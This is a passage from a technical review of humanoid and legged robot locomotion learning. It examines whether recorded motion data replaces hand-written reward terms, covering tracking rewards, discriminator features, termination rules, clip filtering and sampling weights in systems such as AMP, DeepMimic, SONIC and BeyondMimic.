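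The throwing result is better evidence than the striking result that motion data can supply a missing specification. In the throwing task, the reward ranked running and throwing equally, and only the recording distinguished them. In the striking task, the reward already ranked hitting above missing, so the recording helped the search but did not correct the ranking.

### One reward for 317,189 clips

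A single pitch or a few seconds of trotting leaves open whether the approach works for a wide range of behavior. The strongest current evidence comes from *SONIC*, NVIDIA's tracking controller for the Unitree G1. Its training set contains 317,189 clips lasting 611 hours in total. They cover 8,447 kinds of movement, including walking, dancing, sword fighting and limping. One policy learns all of them with one reward:

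- Seven tracking terms compare the robot with the clip. They cover the position and orientation of the robot's root, the positions, orientations and two kinds of velocity of its body parts, and the positions of its head, wrists and ankles.
- Five penalties discourage abrupt changes of action, joints past their limits, unwanted contacts, shaking of the head and wrists, and high acceleration at the ankles.

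People still chose these 12 terms and their weights, but the list did not grow with the number of behaviors. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's tracker also has 12 terms, for a far smaller set of clips. A hand-written reward would need new terms for many of these movements, since a reward for walking forward gives little guidance about dancing.

The NVIDIA team tested the policy on 7,016 clips from 182 kinds of movement that were absent from the training data. It completed 98.5 percent of them in a different simulator from the one used in training, with an average joint position error of 2.4 centimeters. A trial failed if the height of the root, a hand or a foot strayed more than 25 centimeters from the reference. On a real G1, the policy completed 123 of 124 motions.

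SONIC's closest rival in the simulated test was BeyondMimic, a 2025 tracker that the team retrained to follow many clips. It completed 82.0 percent, but it learned from a different dataset, so the gap reflects the data at least as much as the method. SONIC's own success rates rose as the team increased the training data from 4 million frames to 100 million.

The team also compared SONIC with OpenHomie, a 2025 walking controller trained on a hand-written reward. A motion planner turned each velocity command into a reference motion for SONIC to follow. For commands from 0 to 5 meters per second, SONIC stayed upright in 197 of 200 runs and OpenHomie in 86. Most of the difference came from commands above about 2 meters per second, where OpenHomie's survival rate fell sharply. In a separate test capped at that speed, its best version survived 95 percent of runs. The two controllers' errors in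 following the commanded speed also cross over between the slow and fast ranges, which suggests that OpenHomie followed slow commands more closely. The hand-written reward was competitive for ordinary walking, but SONIC was far better at running speeds.

SONIC is strong evidence that one short reward can specify thousands of movements when recordings supply the detail. It is weaker evidence about properties that nobody specified. Its success measure is based on staying near the reference motion, and SONIC lists the lack of a formal treatment of safety and energy efficiency as a limitation.

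### Whether the data or the method deserves the credit

Li and colleagues object to how researchers use results like those from the A1. They argue that naturalness, energy efficiency and cost of transport depend heavily on the reference data, so a good score may reflect a good recording rather than a good learning algorithm. On this view, if a team trains AMP on a dog's gait and reports a low cost of transport, the result partly reflects the efficiency of the dog's gait.

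The objection is serious for anyone who claims that AMP is a better algorithm than frame-by-frame tracking, but it does not damage the argument that motion data supplies the missing specification. That argument already holds that the efficiency comes from the recordings, and Escontrela and colleagues credit the dog's evolution for it.

Accepting the objection narrows the conclusion. If a policy gets its good properties from the data, it can get bad ones there too, and the algorithm guarantees neither efficiency nor a natural gait. The defensible claim is that good recordings, well fitted to the robot, can supply what the reward lacks, though someone still has to judge which recordings are good.

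Researchers can test the role of the data by changing the dataset while keeping the method fixed, as Peng and colleagues did with AMP, or by adding a motion prior to an otherwise unchanged system, as Choi and colleagues did with a G1. Every policy in the G1 study used the same hand-written reward, which already penalized effort. Some policies also received an AMP style reward based on 127 clips of human walking. The style reward had a weight of 0.1, and everything else had a weight of 0.9.

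The policies with AMP walked more slowly, so Choi and colleagues compared the cost of transport at equal actual speeds. Averaged over three training runs, AMP lowered the cost for forward commands by about 12 percent, from 0.564 to 0.498. These values include the power absorbed in braking, so they are not comparable with those for the A1. On the real robot, AMP lowered the cost by about 10 percent for walking forward, 17 percent for sideways and 19 percent for backward. The hardware figures come from one policy per condition and a few walks in each direction.

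This saving is smaller than the one on the A1 but more convincing, because the recordings improved a reward that already had a term for effort. However, the average error in following the commanded speed rose from 0.110 to 0.256 meters per second. The share of trials in which the robot failed to make progress also rose, from 0.02 to 16 percent, with large differences between training runs. Choi and colleagues attribute both changes to slower acceleration.

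They also measured the power at each joint, which directly tests whether the robot learned more than poses. Human walkers push off with the ankle just before the foot leaves the ground. The robot barely pushed off without AMP, at 0.0045 joules per kilogram per stride, but produced about seven times as much with it, at 0.0336. The policy learned the push-off by learning to reproduce the recorded motion.

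The robot adopted the timing of a human push-off, but not how humans distribute work across their joints. In human walking, the ankles supply 40 to 50 percent of the positive joint power. With AMP, the robot's ankles supplied 11 percent of the positive work done by its ankles, knees and hips, up from 5 percent, and its hips supplied 72 percent. This fits Choi and colleagues' warning that similar poses can involve quite different motor work.

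### Natural walking without motion data

If people can write a reward that produces natural walking, the specification was never out of reach. Seo and colleagues' humanoid reward is a recent example that uses no motion data. Counting each kind of velocity and each foot penalty separately, it has nine terms:

1. match the commanded linear velocity;
2. match the commanded turning rate;
3. lift the swinging foot to a target height;
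4. stay near a default pose;
5. keep the feet parallel;
6. keep the feet from crossing;
7. stay up, with a bonus for every step without a fall;
8. keep the torso upright;
9. avoid abrupt changes of action.

Only the first two describe the task, and the others amount to a short description of sensible walking. Seo and colleagues describe the behavior as natural, but their learning curves for walking measure only how well the robots matched the commanded velocity. Readers have to judge from video whether the gait is as natural as one learned from recordings.

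Peng, Bao and Zhou (2025), in *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion*, tried to write the human qualities down explicitly. They observed that learned gaits often look too crouched or waste energy, and they turned findings from biomechanics into reward terms for straight knees, a push-off and coordinated arms. Their term for the arms is:

R = −L² − 0.4(L_left − L_right)²

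L is the whole body's angular momentum about the vertical axis, and L_left and L_right are the two arms' contributions. The first part penalizes twisting of the body. The second part is zero when the arms contribute equally, which happens when one swings forward as the other swings back. The formula therefore encourages a human arm swing without using any recorded arm movement. The full reward has at least 14 terms. The resulting policy stood and walked on a real G1 and also ran in simulation.

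This work weakens the claim that people cannot write down what makes movement natural. For walking, biomechanics already provides much of the description. The traits that Peng, Bao and Zhou specified by hand overlap with those that recordings added in the experiment by Choi and colleagues, where the robot trained with AMP stood more upright, swung its arms more naturally and pushed off with its ankles.

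Designers can also pursue efficiency without motion data, as Choi and colleagues do in their main proposal. Early in training, their method tilts gravity by up to 5 degrees, as if the robot were walking downhill, and penalizes the energy the motors put in. It removes both the tilt and the penalty before training ends. In a study limited to forward walking, this lowered the cost of transport by 7 to 15 percent, with no measurable loss in following the commanded speed. When the robot had to learn to walk in every direction, the reduction for forward commands was only about 4 percent, compared with 12 percent from AMP and 19 percent from the two together.

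Reference motion can help where hand-written reward terms fail. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) describes a humanoid trained with AMP on several kinds of reference motion. Without the low-speed reference, it took rapid, inefficient steps and barely lifted its feet, and reward terms alone did not correct this. Engineers had also produced this reference, however, using a model-based method rather than a human recording.

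Even where hand-written terms work, each gait needs its own. Peng, Bao and Zhou switch on different reward terms for standing, walking and running, and each set required its own knowledge of how people move. The case for motion data is therefore weakest for steady walking, which researchers understand well, and strongest for movements that nobody has analyzed in this way. Seo and colleagues used their nine terms for walking, but they rewarded a G1 for tracking human motion to make it lift a box or dance for more than two minutes.

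## The case that the specification has only moved

A robot can learn to dance by tracking a recording, even if its reward contains no term for dancing. But someone still has to choose which recordings to use, which parts of the movement to compare, how heavily to penalize each kind of error, and when to end a trial early. On the view that the specification has only moved, these choices define the desired behavior just as terms, weights and penalties did in a hand-written reward, and mistakes in them lead to the wrong behavior in the same way.

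### Features in place of terms

Peng and colleagues presented AMP as a way to "obviate the need to manually design imitation objectives". Li and colleagues dispute such claims in a list of ten common beliefs about imitation methods. They grant that a discriminator learns its own measure of similarity, although early in training it may rate everything the policy does as equally far from the data. But they argue that it still needs hand-crafted features, because a designer selects its inputs much as one selects the terms of a reward. The discriminator misses differences that matter if it has too few features, and if it has too many it can quickly overfit and give the policy little guidance.

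AMP's discriminator takes as input three of the four quantities in DeepMimic's tracking reward: joint rotations, joint velocities, and the positions of the hands and feet. This overlap supports the comparison between the two.

Even an ideal discriminator cannot make up for a missing feature. It compares how often a transition occurs in the data and in the policy's movement, but it cannot distinguish two transitions with identical features. If the features left out neck rotation, a character could shake its head at every step and still receive the full style reward. More recordings would not help, because the head movements in them would never reach the discriminator.

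Li and colleagues also argue that adversarial methods do not avoid hand-tuned weights. The size of each input affects how strongly the discriminator responds to it, so scaling acts as an implicit weighting. This objection is weaker in theory than the one about features, because the ideal discriminator's output depends only on the ratio of two probability densities. A change of units multiplies both densities by the same factor and leaves the ratio unchanged.

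In practice, scaling matters partly because the gradient penalty grows with the square of the discriminator's slope with respect to each feature. If a designer enters hand positions in centimeters instead of meters, the numbers become 100 times larger, so the same sensitivity to hand position requires a slope 100 times smaller and the penalty is 10,000 times smaller. The discriminator can then become much more sensitive to the hands than to the rest of the body, though nobody chose a weight for them. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the effect of units, but it also magnifies features that barely vary in the recordings.

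### Termination rules and clip selection in place of penalties

Most penalties in a hand-written reward discourage bad movement. Ending a trial early has the same effect, because the policy loses all the reward it could still have earned. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of up to 1 per step, that loss can reach 100. DeepMimic describes early termination as another way to shape the reward.

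The right rule, like the right penalty, depends on the skill. Peng and colleagues switched off AMP's rule against ground contact when the skill was rolling or getting up after a fall.

*KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) shows how much can depend on a termination rule. The researchers wanted a Unitree G1 humanoid to track a martial-arts motion and recover from falls, so they started some training trials with the robot on the ground. Under the original rule, every such trial ended after one step and the robot learned nothing. When they allowed three seconds before termination, the robot survived for about that long but neither stood up nor followed the motion.

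Recovery worked only after the designers added rewards for the robot's height and for the orientation of its root, the body part that serves as the reference point for the rest. Without the height reward, the robot tracked part of the motion but did not recover from falls. Without the orientation reward, training collapsed. With both rewards, the policy tracked about as accurately as one trained without falls, but needed roughly 16,000 training iterations instead of 2,500. These tests cover a single motion, but they show that a termination rule blocked an intended behavior and that the designers had to add two hand-written reward terms to make it possible.

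Instead of penalizing jerky steps, a designer can also delete the clips that contain them. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) started from two large motion-capture collections and removed motions the robot could not perform, low-quality sequences and near-duplicates, which left about 3.5 hours. The paper argues that a small, clean dataset trains a better policy than a large one full of poor clips. If that is right, deciding what counts as a poor clip is an important part of the specification.

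| Decision in a hand-written reward | Where it sits with recorded motion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which terms to include | The features that the tracking reward or discriminator compares | AMP's inputs for the pelvis, joints, hands and feet |
| How much each term counts | Input scaling for a discriminator; weights and error tolerances for a tracking reward | DeepMimic's 0.65 for pose and 0.1 for the center of mass |
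| How much the manner of moving counts against the task | The style weight | 0.7 in DeepMimic, 0.5 in AMP |
| Penalties for falling or crawling | Termination rules | Ending a trial when the torso touches the ground |
| Penalties for jerky or awkward movement | Clip selection | Deleting low-quality sequences |

### What an error costs in DeepMimic

A tracking reward implicitly sets a penalty for every kind of error. DeepMimic's constants make these penalties easy to calculate. A perfect match earns a tracking reward of 1, and the table shows how much one error reduces this reward when everything else matches the clip.

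| Error | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One joint 0.5 radians (29 degrees) off | 0.65 × (1 − exp(−2 × 0.5²)) | 0.256 |
| One hand or foot 10 centimeters off | 0.15 × (1 − exp(−40 × 0.1²)) | 0.049 |
| Center of mass 10 centimeters off | 0.1 × (1 − exp(−10 × 0.1²)) | 0.0095 |
| One joint turning 1 radian per second too fast | 0.1 × (1 − exp(−0.1 × 1²)) | 0.0095 |

Under the designers' choices, the misplaced joint therefore lowers the reward about 27 times as much as the misplaced center of mass. The four weights alone do not determine this ratio, because the constants inside the exponentials differ too. For example, the weight for hands and feet is 1.5 times the weight for the center of mass, yet a 10-centimeter error lowers the reward about five times as much at a hand as at the center of mass.

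The ratio also depends on the size of the error. A joint only 0.1 radians off lowers the reward by 0.013, not much more than a center of mass 10 centimeters off. If two joints are each 0.5 radians off, the second adds only 0.155 to the loss from the first, so the formula penalizes a few badly placed joints less than the same total squared error spread across separate terms.

In practice, errors tend to occur together. If a character matches every joint angle but stands 10 centimeters to one side of the recorded path, its hands, feet and center of mass are all 10 centimeters off. Its reward drops by 0.129, about half as much as it does for the single misplaced joint.

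These penalties also determine when the policy should depart from the clip to do its task. After the style weight of 0.7 is applied, the misplaced joint lowers the total reward by 0.179. The task reward has a weight of 0.3, so the departure is worthwhile only if it raises the task reward by about 0.6 out of a possible 1. Moving the center of mass by 10 centimeters is worthwhile if it raises the task reward by just 0.02.

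Such trade-offs may suit an animated character, since viewers readily notice a bent arm and may not notice a small shift in position. They could be much less suitable for a robot on a narrow walkway. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a person defined their similarity measure and that its weights require care.

### When the prices matter

Tracking weights have less influence than the weights in a hand-written reward, whose terms usually conflict. For example, moving faster takes more torque, so changing the weights changes the best gait. The terms of a tracking reward all reach their maximum at the same movement, the clip itself. If the robot can reproduce the clip exactly and no other reward or penalty interferes, every set of positive weights has the same best behavior.

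This is a strong argument against the claim that the specification has *only* moved. Its strength depends on how closely a robot can match its motion clips. A robot's body differs from a human's, pushes knock it off course, and a task reward may pull it away from the clips. Some error then remains, and the weights on the different kinds of error influence how much of each is left.

Amadio and Mingo Hoffman retrained TWIST2, an existing tracking system, on the same clips as their own system and for the same number of iterations. Both systems completed every test motion without falling. TWIST2 placed the main body parts 10 percent more accurately, but its errors were 51 percent larger in the orientation of those parts and 38 percent larger in joint angles. The two systems differ in more than their rewards, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward weights. It does show that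 the recordings did not determine which aspects of the motion a robot would reproduce best.

Amadio and Mingo Hoffman also kept the clips and the reward fixed while making most of the robot's joints stiffer and changing how the policy's outputs translate into joint targets. Tracking accuracy changed little, but in a crouching test on the real robot, the highest torque at any joint rose from 54.5 to 75.2 newton-meters, while the average stayed the same. High peak loads can matter to an engineer, but neither the clips nor the tracking terms limited them.

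A designer can also choose not to penalize an error. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong et al., 2025) shifts the target poses of most body parts to wherever the robot currently stands. For those parts, it keeps the recorded height but ignores horizontal drift, because pushes and modeling errors make some drift unavoidable. Finishing a meter from the recorded spot matters little in a dance, but a robot that has to put a box on a table would need a different rule. *BeyondMimic* offers an optional reward for staying on the recorded path.

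### The penalties that remain

Liao and colleagues tried to keep hand-written terms to a minimum. Their main reward has four equally weighted tracking terms, for the position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity of selected body parts. They set the error tolerance of each by experiment. Three penalties remain, which they consider critical for making a policy trained in simulation work on a real robot:

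- a penalty for joints that leave a safe range;
- a penalty for abrupt changes of action, which prevents jitter;
- a penalty for contact between parts of the robot's own body, not counting end effectors such as the hands and feet.

Several trackers use similar lists of penalties. *PhyGile* (2026), *ZeroWBC* (2026) and *SceneBot* (2026) each have three, with identical scales. *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) and *DexWeave* (2026), which covers walking while handling objects, each describe a fourth kind.

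| Tracker | Change of action | Joint past its limit | Unwanted contact | Other penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PhyGile* | −0.1 | −10 | −0.1 | None |
| *ZeroWBC* | −0.1 | −10 | −0.1 | None |
| *SceneBot* | −0.1 | −10 | −0.1 | None |
| *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* | −0.2 | −10 | −0.1 | Joint acceleration, −10⁻⁶ |
| *DexWeave* | −0.1 | −10 | −0.1 | Rapid reversals of action, −0.05 at the waist and −0.01 at the legs |
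| Amadio and Mingo Hoffman | −0.1 | −10 | None | Foot force above 300 newtons, −0.0005; sliding feet, −0.1 |

The penalties on actions and joint acceleration suppress shaking. The joint-limit penalty protects the hardware. The contact penalty discourages the robot from hitting the ground or other objects with parts such as its knees or torso. The penalties on foot force and sliding encourage the robot to step softly and without slipping.

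This is a real reduction from the 13 style terms in Escontrela and colleagues' hand-written reward. None of these six trackers penalizes a bouncing trunk or rewards longer steps, because the clips already show how the trunk and feet should move. Most of the remaining penalties concern things that motion capture of a person leaves out, such as motor commands, contact forces and the robot's joint limits, including how far a G1's knee can bend.

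A short list of penalties can still have a large effect. Four of these trackers subtract 10 from the reward at each step for every joint past its limit. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's reward gives 6.5 per step for perfect tracking. If the tracking terms elsewhere have similar weights, a robot that exceeds one joint limit loses more than it could gain from perfect imitation. Most engineers would probably endorse that priority, but a person still set it by choosing the size of the penalty.

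Some current trackers still use many reward terms. *CLOT* (2026), a system for controlling a humanoid remotely, adds rewards for staying up and for time with the feet in the air, along with penalties for high torque, abrupt actions, unstable contact, exceeding joint limits and collisions. Its air-time reward has a weight of 160 and its tracking terms have weights of at most 1.6, but these are not directly comparable because an air-time reward is usually given only when a foot lands. *CLOT* combines recorded motion with this air-time term, which designers of hand-written rewards use to prevent shuffling.

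### One setting for many skills

Defenders of motion data can accept that people still set weights and penalties, and reply that this happens only once. DeepMimic used the same tracking reward for 24 humanoid skills, from walking to headspins, and for characters as different as a T-Rex and a dragon. It also kept the style weight at 0.7 for every task. AMP used a style weight of 0.5 for all tasks, including dribbling a ball, striking a target and crossing obstacles.

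BeyondMimic provides stronger evidence because its policies ran on a real robot. Liao and colleagues kept every training setting fixed and randomly chose 25 recordings, most about three minutes long, with at least one from each category of motion. Their policies completed all 25 in simulation. On a G1, policies trained with the same settings balanced on one leg, turned two cartwheels in a row and did the moonwalk. Reward weights chosen to suit one skill would be unlikely to produce such a range of results.

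The reply therefore succeeds against the claim that using recordings merely exchanges one set of hand-made choices for another of equal size. The hand-made part is smaller, and each new skill requires less of it. Recent work also shows where reuse stops:

- **Across clips.** For *HuMBLE*, the designers adjust the error tolerance and the scale of the error to each clip, so that the reward stays comparable across different styles of movement. The adjustment follows a rule, so nobody has to retune each clip, but it suggests that one fixed tolerance did not suit their whole dataset.
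- **Across robots.** *MimicAll* (2026) lists one set of tracking weights and tolerances for several humanoids, although each robot keeps its own motor settings. By contrast, *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* has separate weights and tolerances for a four-legged robot and two humanoids, and its humanoid rewards include extra terms to shape the gait.
- **Across tasks and simulators.** *UniLab* (2026), a framework for training robots, tracks a dance, a shuttle run and a flip off a wall. Its reward scales vary with both the task and the simulator.

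Reuse also spreads mistakes. Four of the trackers in the table use the same three penalties at the same scales (−0.1, −10 and −0.1). Their agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are right, because research teams often adapt one another's code and settings. *UniAct* (2025), for example, describes its tracker as an adaptation of BeyondMimic and also uses −0.1 for changes of action and for unwanted contact.

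The contact penalty is a shared setting that can be wrong for some skills. *SceneBot* penalizes the robot 0.1 per step for each body part, other than the ankles and wrists, that touches something with a force above 1 newton. *ZeroWBC* has a similar rule that permits hand contact so that the robot can crawl. These rules suit walking, but they conflict with a recording of someone kneeling, in which a knee touches the floor.

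Suppose a robot follows that recording but holds its knee 2 centimeters above the floor. With *SceneBot's* tolerance of 0.3 meters, the position term falls by at most 1 − exp(−0.02² / 0.3²), or 0.0044, while the robot avoids a penalty of 0.1, which is more than 20 times as large. Small losses in the other tracking terms are unlikely to close this gap. If the robot can keep its balance and no other term rewards the contact, it scores highest by holding its knee above the floor instead of kneeling. This is reward misspecification in the strict sense, and it would affect kneeling, sitting and lying down.

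*SceneBot* does have such a term, which adds 0.5 for making a contact that the reference labels as desired. If the labels include the knee, resting it on the floor gains 0.5 and loses 0.1, so the robot should kneel. This fix requires one more hand-written term and labels for the data, but it can correct every labeled motion at once.

It is less clear how often the contact penalty spoils a movement in practice. A penalty of 0.1 is small compared with the tracking reward, and hovering above the ground to avoid it may be hard for a real robot. Liao and colleagues had a G1 perform parts of two recordings of falling and getting up, although they penalized self-contact, not contact with the ground. *Embrace Collisions* (2025), which trains humanoids on motions where any part of the body may touch the ground, reports that termination rules and rewards are hard to design for such motions. It attributes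 the difficulty to the lack of extreme torso movement in earlier humanoid research.

A shared mistake is easiest to find when it ruins one skill and leaves the others intact, as the termination rule did in *KungfuAthleteBot*. A mistake that slightly distorts every skill is harder to notice, especially if researchers evaluate the policy with the same formula that trained it. *DeepMimic*'s main results, for example, give each skill's score as a fraction of the maximum reward, from 0.485 for a humanoid's frontflip to 0.985 for its walk. A high score shows that the character did what the formula rewards, but not whether the formula should have penalized a misplaced center of mass more heavily.

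## What the dataset contains and how often

Advocates of motion data treat a set of recordings as describing the behavior the designer wants. Critics reply that it only describes what certain performers did, and that the share of each behavior often reflects which recordings were available. The dispute therefore depends partly on how closely a dataset matches the designer's intent, and on what happens when it doesn't.

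### Walking clips, running clips and both

In the 2021 AMP paper, Peng and colleagues changed the clips but kept the method and task the same. A simulated humanoid had to move in a given direction at a target speed chosen at random between 1 and 5 meters per second. They trained three policies per dataset and measured task return on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Length | Clips | Performers | Task return |
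|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, jogging and running | 434.1 s | 56 | 8 | 0.90 |
| Walking only | 229.6 s | 9 | 5 | 0.46 |
| Running only | 204.4 s | 47 | 3 | 0.63 |
| Zombie walk (target speed always 1 m/s) | 18.3 s | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |

With the mixed clips, the humanoid walked at about 1 meter per second, jogged at about 2.5 and ran fast as the target approached 4.5. With walking clips only, it never ran and so missed the faster targets. With running clips only, it could not match the slower ones.

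The zombie result is not comparable with the others, although it appears best, because Peng and colleagues fixed the target speed at 1 meter per second for slow styles, so the zombie never had to move faster. In two other tasks, the return was lower with the zombie clip than with the mixed clips, at 0.50 versus 0.63 for reaching a location and 0.60 versus 0.78 for dribbling a ball.

The policy trained on the mixed dataset changed gait sensibly without a reward term describing those changes, which supports the advocates. But the policy trained only on walking clips kept walking, even though the task reward plainly favored matching a target of 5 meters per second. This supports the critics, because a designer who wants a fast humanoid and supplies only walking clips has made much the same mistake as one who leaves a term out of a reward. The mistake shows up here in the low task return, but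 it would be harder to notice if the missing behavior did not affect that return.

However, the clips also supply the starting poses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the style reward. The policy trained with walking clips never began a trial in a running pose.

### Clip frequency as a weight

Because an ideal discriminator compares how often a movement occurs in the data and in the policy's behavior, the number of clips of each kind affects the reward. Suppose that walking makes up a share f of a dataset and running makes up the rest. A policy that only walks, and otherwise reproduces the walking clips perfectly, earns this style reward at each step:

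rˢ = 1 − (1 / (1 + f))²

| Share of walking in the data | Style reward for only walking | Extra style reward for a first few running steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The policy almost never runs, so its first running steps earn close to 1, and the last column reflects this. At AMP's style weight of 0.5, the incentive to start running is about 0.41 per step in the first row and 0.14 in the last. A designer who deletes or copies clips changes how strongly the reward favors running without changing the style weight.

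These figures come from a calculation for the ideal discriminator, not an experiment.

The proportions of motions in a real dataset need not match the task. The lengths, clip counts and performer counts of Peng and colleagues' walking and running sets add up to those of their mixed set, which suggests that about 53 percent of the mixed set was walking. If the target speeds were spread evenly and walking suits speeds below about 2 meters per second, walking suited only a quarter of the targets. The return of 0.90 suggests that this mismatch did little harm.

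In *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of clip frequency directly. Their simulated humanoid had to reach a target location. They added copies of every walking clip and left the other clips alone, so no behavior disappeared from the dataset.

| Copies of each walking clip | AMP's task return | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 408 | |
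| 2 | 395 | −3.2% |
| 5 | 382 | −6.4% |
| 20 | 361 | −11.5% |
| 100 | 361 | −11.5% |

Frequency therefore acts as a weight in real training too, although a hundredfold change had a modest effect. The last increase, from 20 copies to 100, may have changed nothing because walking already dominated the data. If walking began as half the data, 20 copies would make it 95 percent and 100 copies would make it 99 percent. Mo and colleagues measured task success and left movement quality for future work, so the test does not show whether the humanoid's gait got worse.

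Their own method adjusts the weight of each clip to the situation, learning which movements fit from moments when the policy does better than expected. By the end of training, it gave more weight to walking clips when the target was near and to fast running clips when it was far. With this method, the extra walking clips lowered the return by at most 2.8 percent.

On the original dataset, the method also raised AMP's return in all five tasks. For steering, the return rose from 299 to 480. Reweighting does not explain all of these gains. For dribbling, a version that received the situation as an input but weighted all clips equally raised the return from 319 to 441, and the full method reached 456. For dodging a ball, the equal-weight version raised the return only from 424 to 430, while the full method reached 458.

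### Mode collapse

According to the calculation, a policy that only walks has a strong incentive to try running. In practice, though, AMP is prone to mode collapse, where the policy imitates only some of the behaviors in the dataset. Peng and colleagues warn that the behaviors it leaves out may be better for the task.

The gap between theory and practice probably exists because a policy has to run before it can collect the reward for running, and small random changes to a walk mostly produce slightly different walks or stumbles. Training can therefore get stuck at walking, a local optimum. Peng (2025) notes in *MimicKit*, a software framework for motion imitation, that AMP is more prone to this problem than frame-by-frame tracking. In the 2021 experiments, a character that was supposed to learn a front flip shuffled forward instead, which kept it from falling.

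The humanoid trained on mixed clips learned to walk, jog and run, so collapse is not inevitable. Its task probably helped, because no single gait could match every target speed. *T-GMP* (2026), which trains humanoids to cross varied terrain, reports that distinct styles can merge when several cover the same task. The dataset is then a poor guide to what the policy learns. A designer might include five ways of walking and get only one, with no drop in task return to show that the others are missing.

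### What a recording leaves open

A recording mixes what the designer wanted with what the performer happened to do. The zombie clip shows one person for 18.3 seconds. A designer may want the shambling posture without the slow pace, but the clip contains both. AMP's discriminator receives the pelvis velocity as well as the joint angles, so it can treat the pace as part of the style.

Recording more people helps by reducing the share of the data that contains any one person's habit, but it does not remove the habit or affect features that all the performers share. For example, if everyone walked on a flat studio floor, low foot clearance would look like part of normal walking.

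Recordings also give little guidance for situations that nobody recorded. The ideal style reward is 0 for every unrecorded movement, so it gives a controlled recovery from a stumble the same reward as a wild one. A real discriminator may rank the two differently, but that ranking depends on how the network generalizes rather than on a designer's choice.

Policies sometimes do well on motions missing from their dataset. When Peng and colleagues added clips of people getting up from the ground, the humanoid learned to tuck into a roll as it fell forward and then get up, although none of the clips showed that roll. *SONIC* reports mixed results for tracking. Its policy followed an unfamiliar hip-hop dance and a roundhouse kick, but failed at a zombie crawl and at sitting cross-legged. The NVIDIA team attributes the crawl failure to the robot's joint limits and the sitting failure to the pose's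 distance from the training data.

Better weighting cannot fill such gaps. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover a behavior missing from the dataset. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* treats its recordings as too limited for running and jumping, so it switches the motion prior off for both. That choice depended on knowledge of the task and the robot that the recordings could not supply.

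### Rules for removing clips

Large datasets need filtering, especially when software has reconstructed the motion from ordinary video. In *PHUMA*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) started mainly from Humanoid-X, a collection of 231 hours of human motion that relies heavily on internet video. They cut the motion into four-second clips and kept only those that met every rule below, where jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes.

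| Measurement | Rule | What the rule removes |
|---|---|---|
| Jerk at the body's root | Below 50 m/s³ | Abrupt or shaky motion |
| Foot contact score, from 0 to 1 | Above 0.6 | Feet that float above the floor or sink into it |
| Lowest pelvis height | Above 0.6 m | Deep crouching and lying down |
| Highest pelvis height | Below 1.5 m | Floating bodies |
| Horizontal distance from the pelvis to the area spanned by the feet | Below 6 cm | Sitting and off-balance poses |
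| The same distance from the lower spine | Below 11 cm | Sitting and off-balance poses |

Lee and colleagues set these limits by plotting each measurement across the collection and looking at motions along its range. The limits on jerk and maximum height mainly remove reconstruction errors. The other four also exclude movements outside the project's scope, such as sitting. The minimum pelvis height of 0.6 meters, though listed as a data-cleaning rule, is therefore partly a decision about what the robot should learn.

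The filters left 62 hours, about a quarter of the original. A tracking policy's success rate on the project's test motions rose from 50.6 to 87.0 percent. That comparison favors the filters, because the test motions passed the same kind of screening. On 504 videos the team recorded separately, success rose from 39.1 to 79.6 percent, which is stronger evidence that removing bad clips helps.

Adding the other filters to the jerk filter did not help with every kind of movement. For vertical movements in the separate videos, the policy succeeded 59.6 percent of the time with all the filters and 62.8 percent with the jerk filter alone, though this difference is small.

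Other teams use different filtering criteria. *SCRIPT* (2026), which controls simulated humanoids through language, removes clips shorter than 30 frames and clips with almost no movement. It then has a simulated character track the remaining motions, and discards results with an average joint position error of 0.15 meters or more, or an average jerk of 600 m/s³ or more. Lee and colleagues warn that filtering by whether an existing policy can reproduce a motion may reject feasible movements that the policy has never learned.

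A single filtering limit may also suit some movements better than others. *RoMo* (2026), a dataset for generating human motion, warns that very aggressive filtering discards subtle movements. It compares clips within each category and removes the worst 15 percent from most categories, rather than applying one limit on foot sliding to the whole collection. This prevents the filter from removing an entire category whose normal movements look unusual beside the rest, but someone must first define the categories.

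### Rules for repeating clips

Frequency has a different effect in a tracking system, where an operator or planner chooses which motion the policy performs. The sampling rule determines which motions the policy trains on most, and therefore which ones it is likely to perform well.

Many trackers now train more on difficult moments. Liao and colleagues found that starting trials evenly across a long recording spends too much time on easy parts. They divide the recording into one-second bins and start more often in bins where the policy has recently failed. *EGM* (2025) divides a whole collection of clips into one-second bins. Earlier methods chose entire clips, which gave short and long clips equal weight.

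*X-WBC* (2026), a controller for several humanoid robots, gives an unusually complete set of rules:

- It divides motions into one-second bins and raises the probability of bins that often end a trial early.
- It caps the failure rate that it uses for this at 50 times the average.
- It mixes in uniform sampling with a weight of 0.1, so that easy motions still appear.
- It removes bins with a failure rate of 98 percent.

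Without the last rule, the policy would constantly fail on a damaged clip that no robot could follow, and would spend a large share of its practice on it. The designers report that the rule mainly removes severe retargeting errors and implausible snippets. But failure alone does not show whether a clip is damaged or is a difficult stunt that the policy has yet to learn.

Failure rates also measure how difficult a passage is, not how important it is. *RedirectMimic* (2026) trains a humanoid to replace selected parts of a reference motion. The robot may find the original version of such a part easy to follow. It then rarely fails there, so sampling by failure adds no extra practice, even though the robot is performing the wrong movement. The designers therefore had to mark where the intended motion differed from the reference and draw some starting points from a separate pool of these edited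 passages.

### A separate discriminator for each skill

Labels are another way to control which clips matter. A separate discriminator for walking compares the policy's walking only with recorded walking. In the ideal case, a policy that reproduces those clips perfectly receives a style reward of 0.75 when the command is to walk, whether walking makes up 10 or 90 percent of the dataset.

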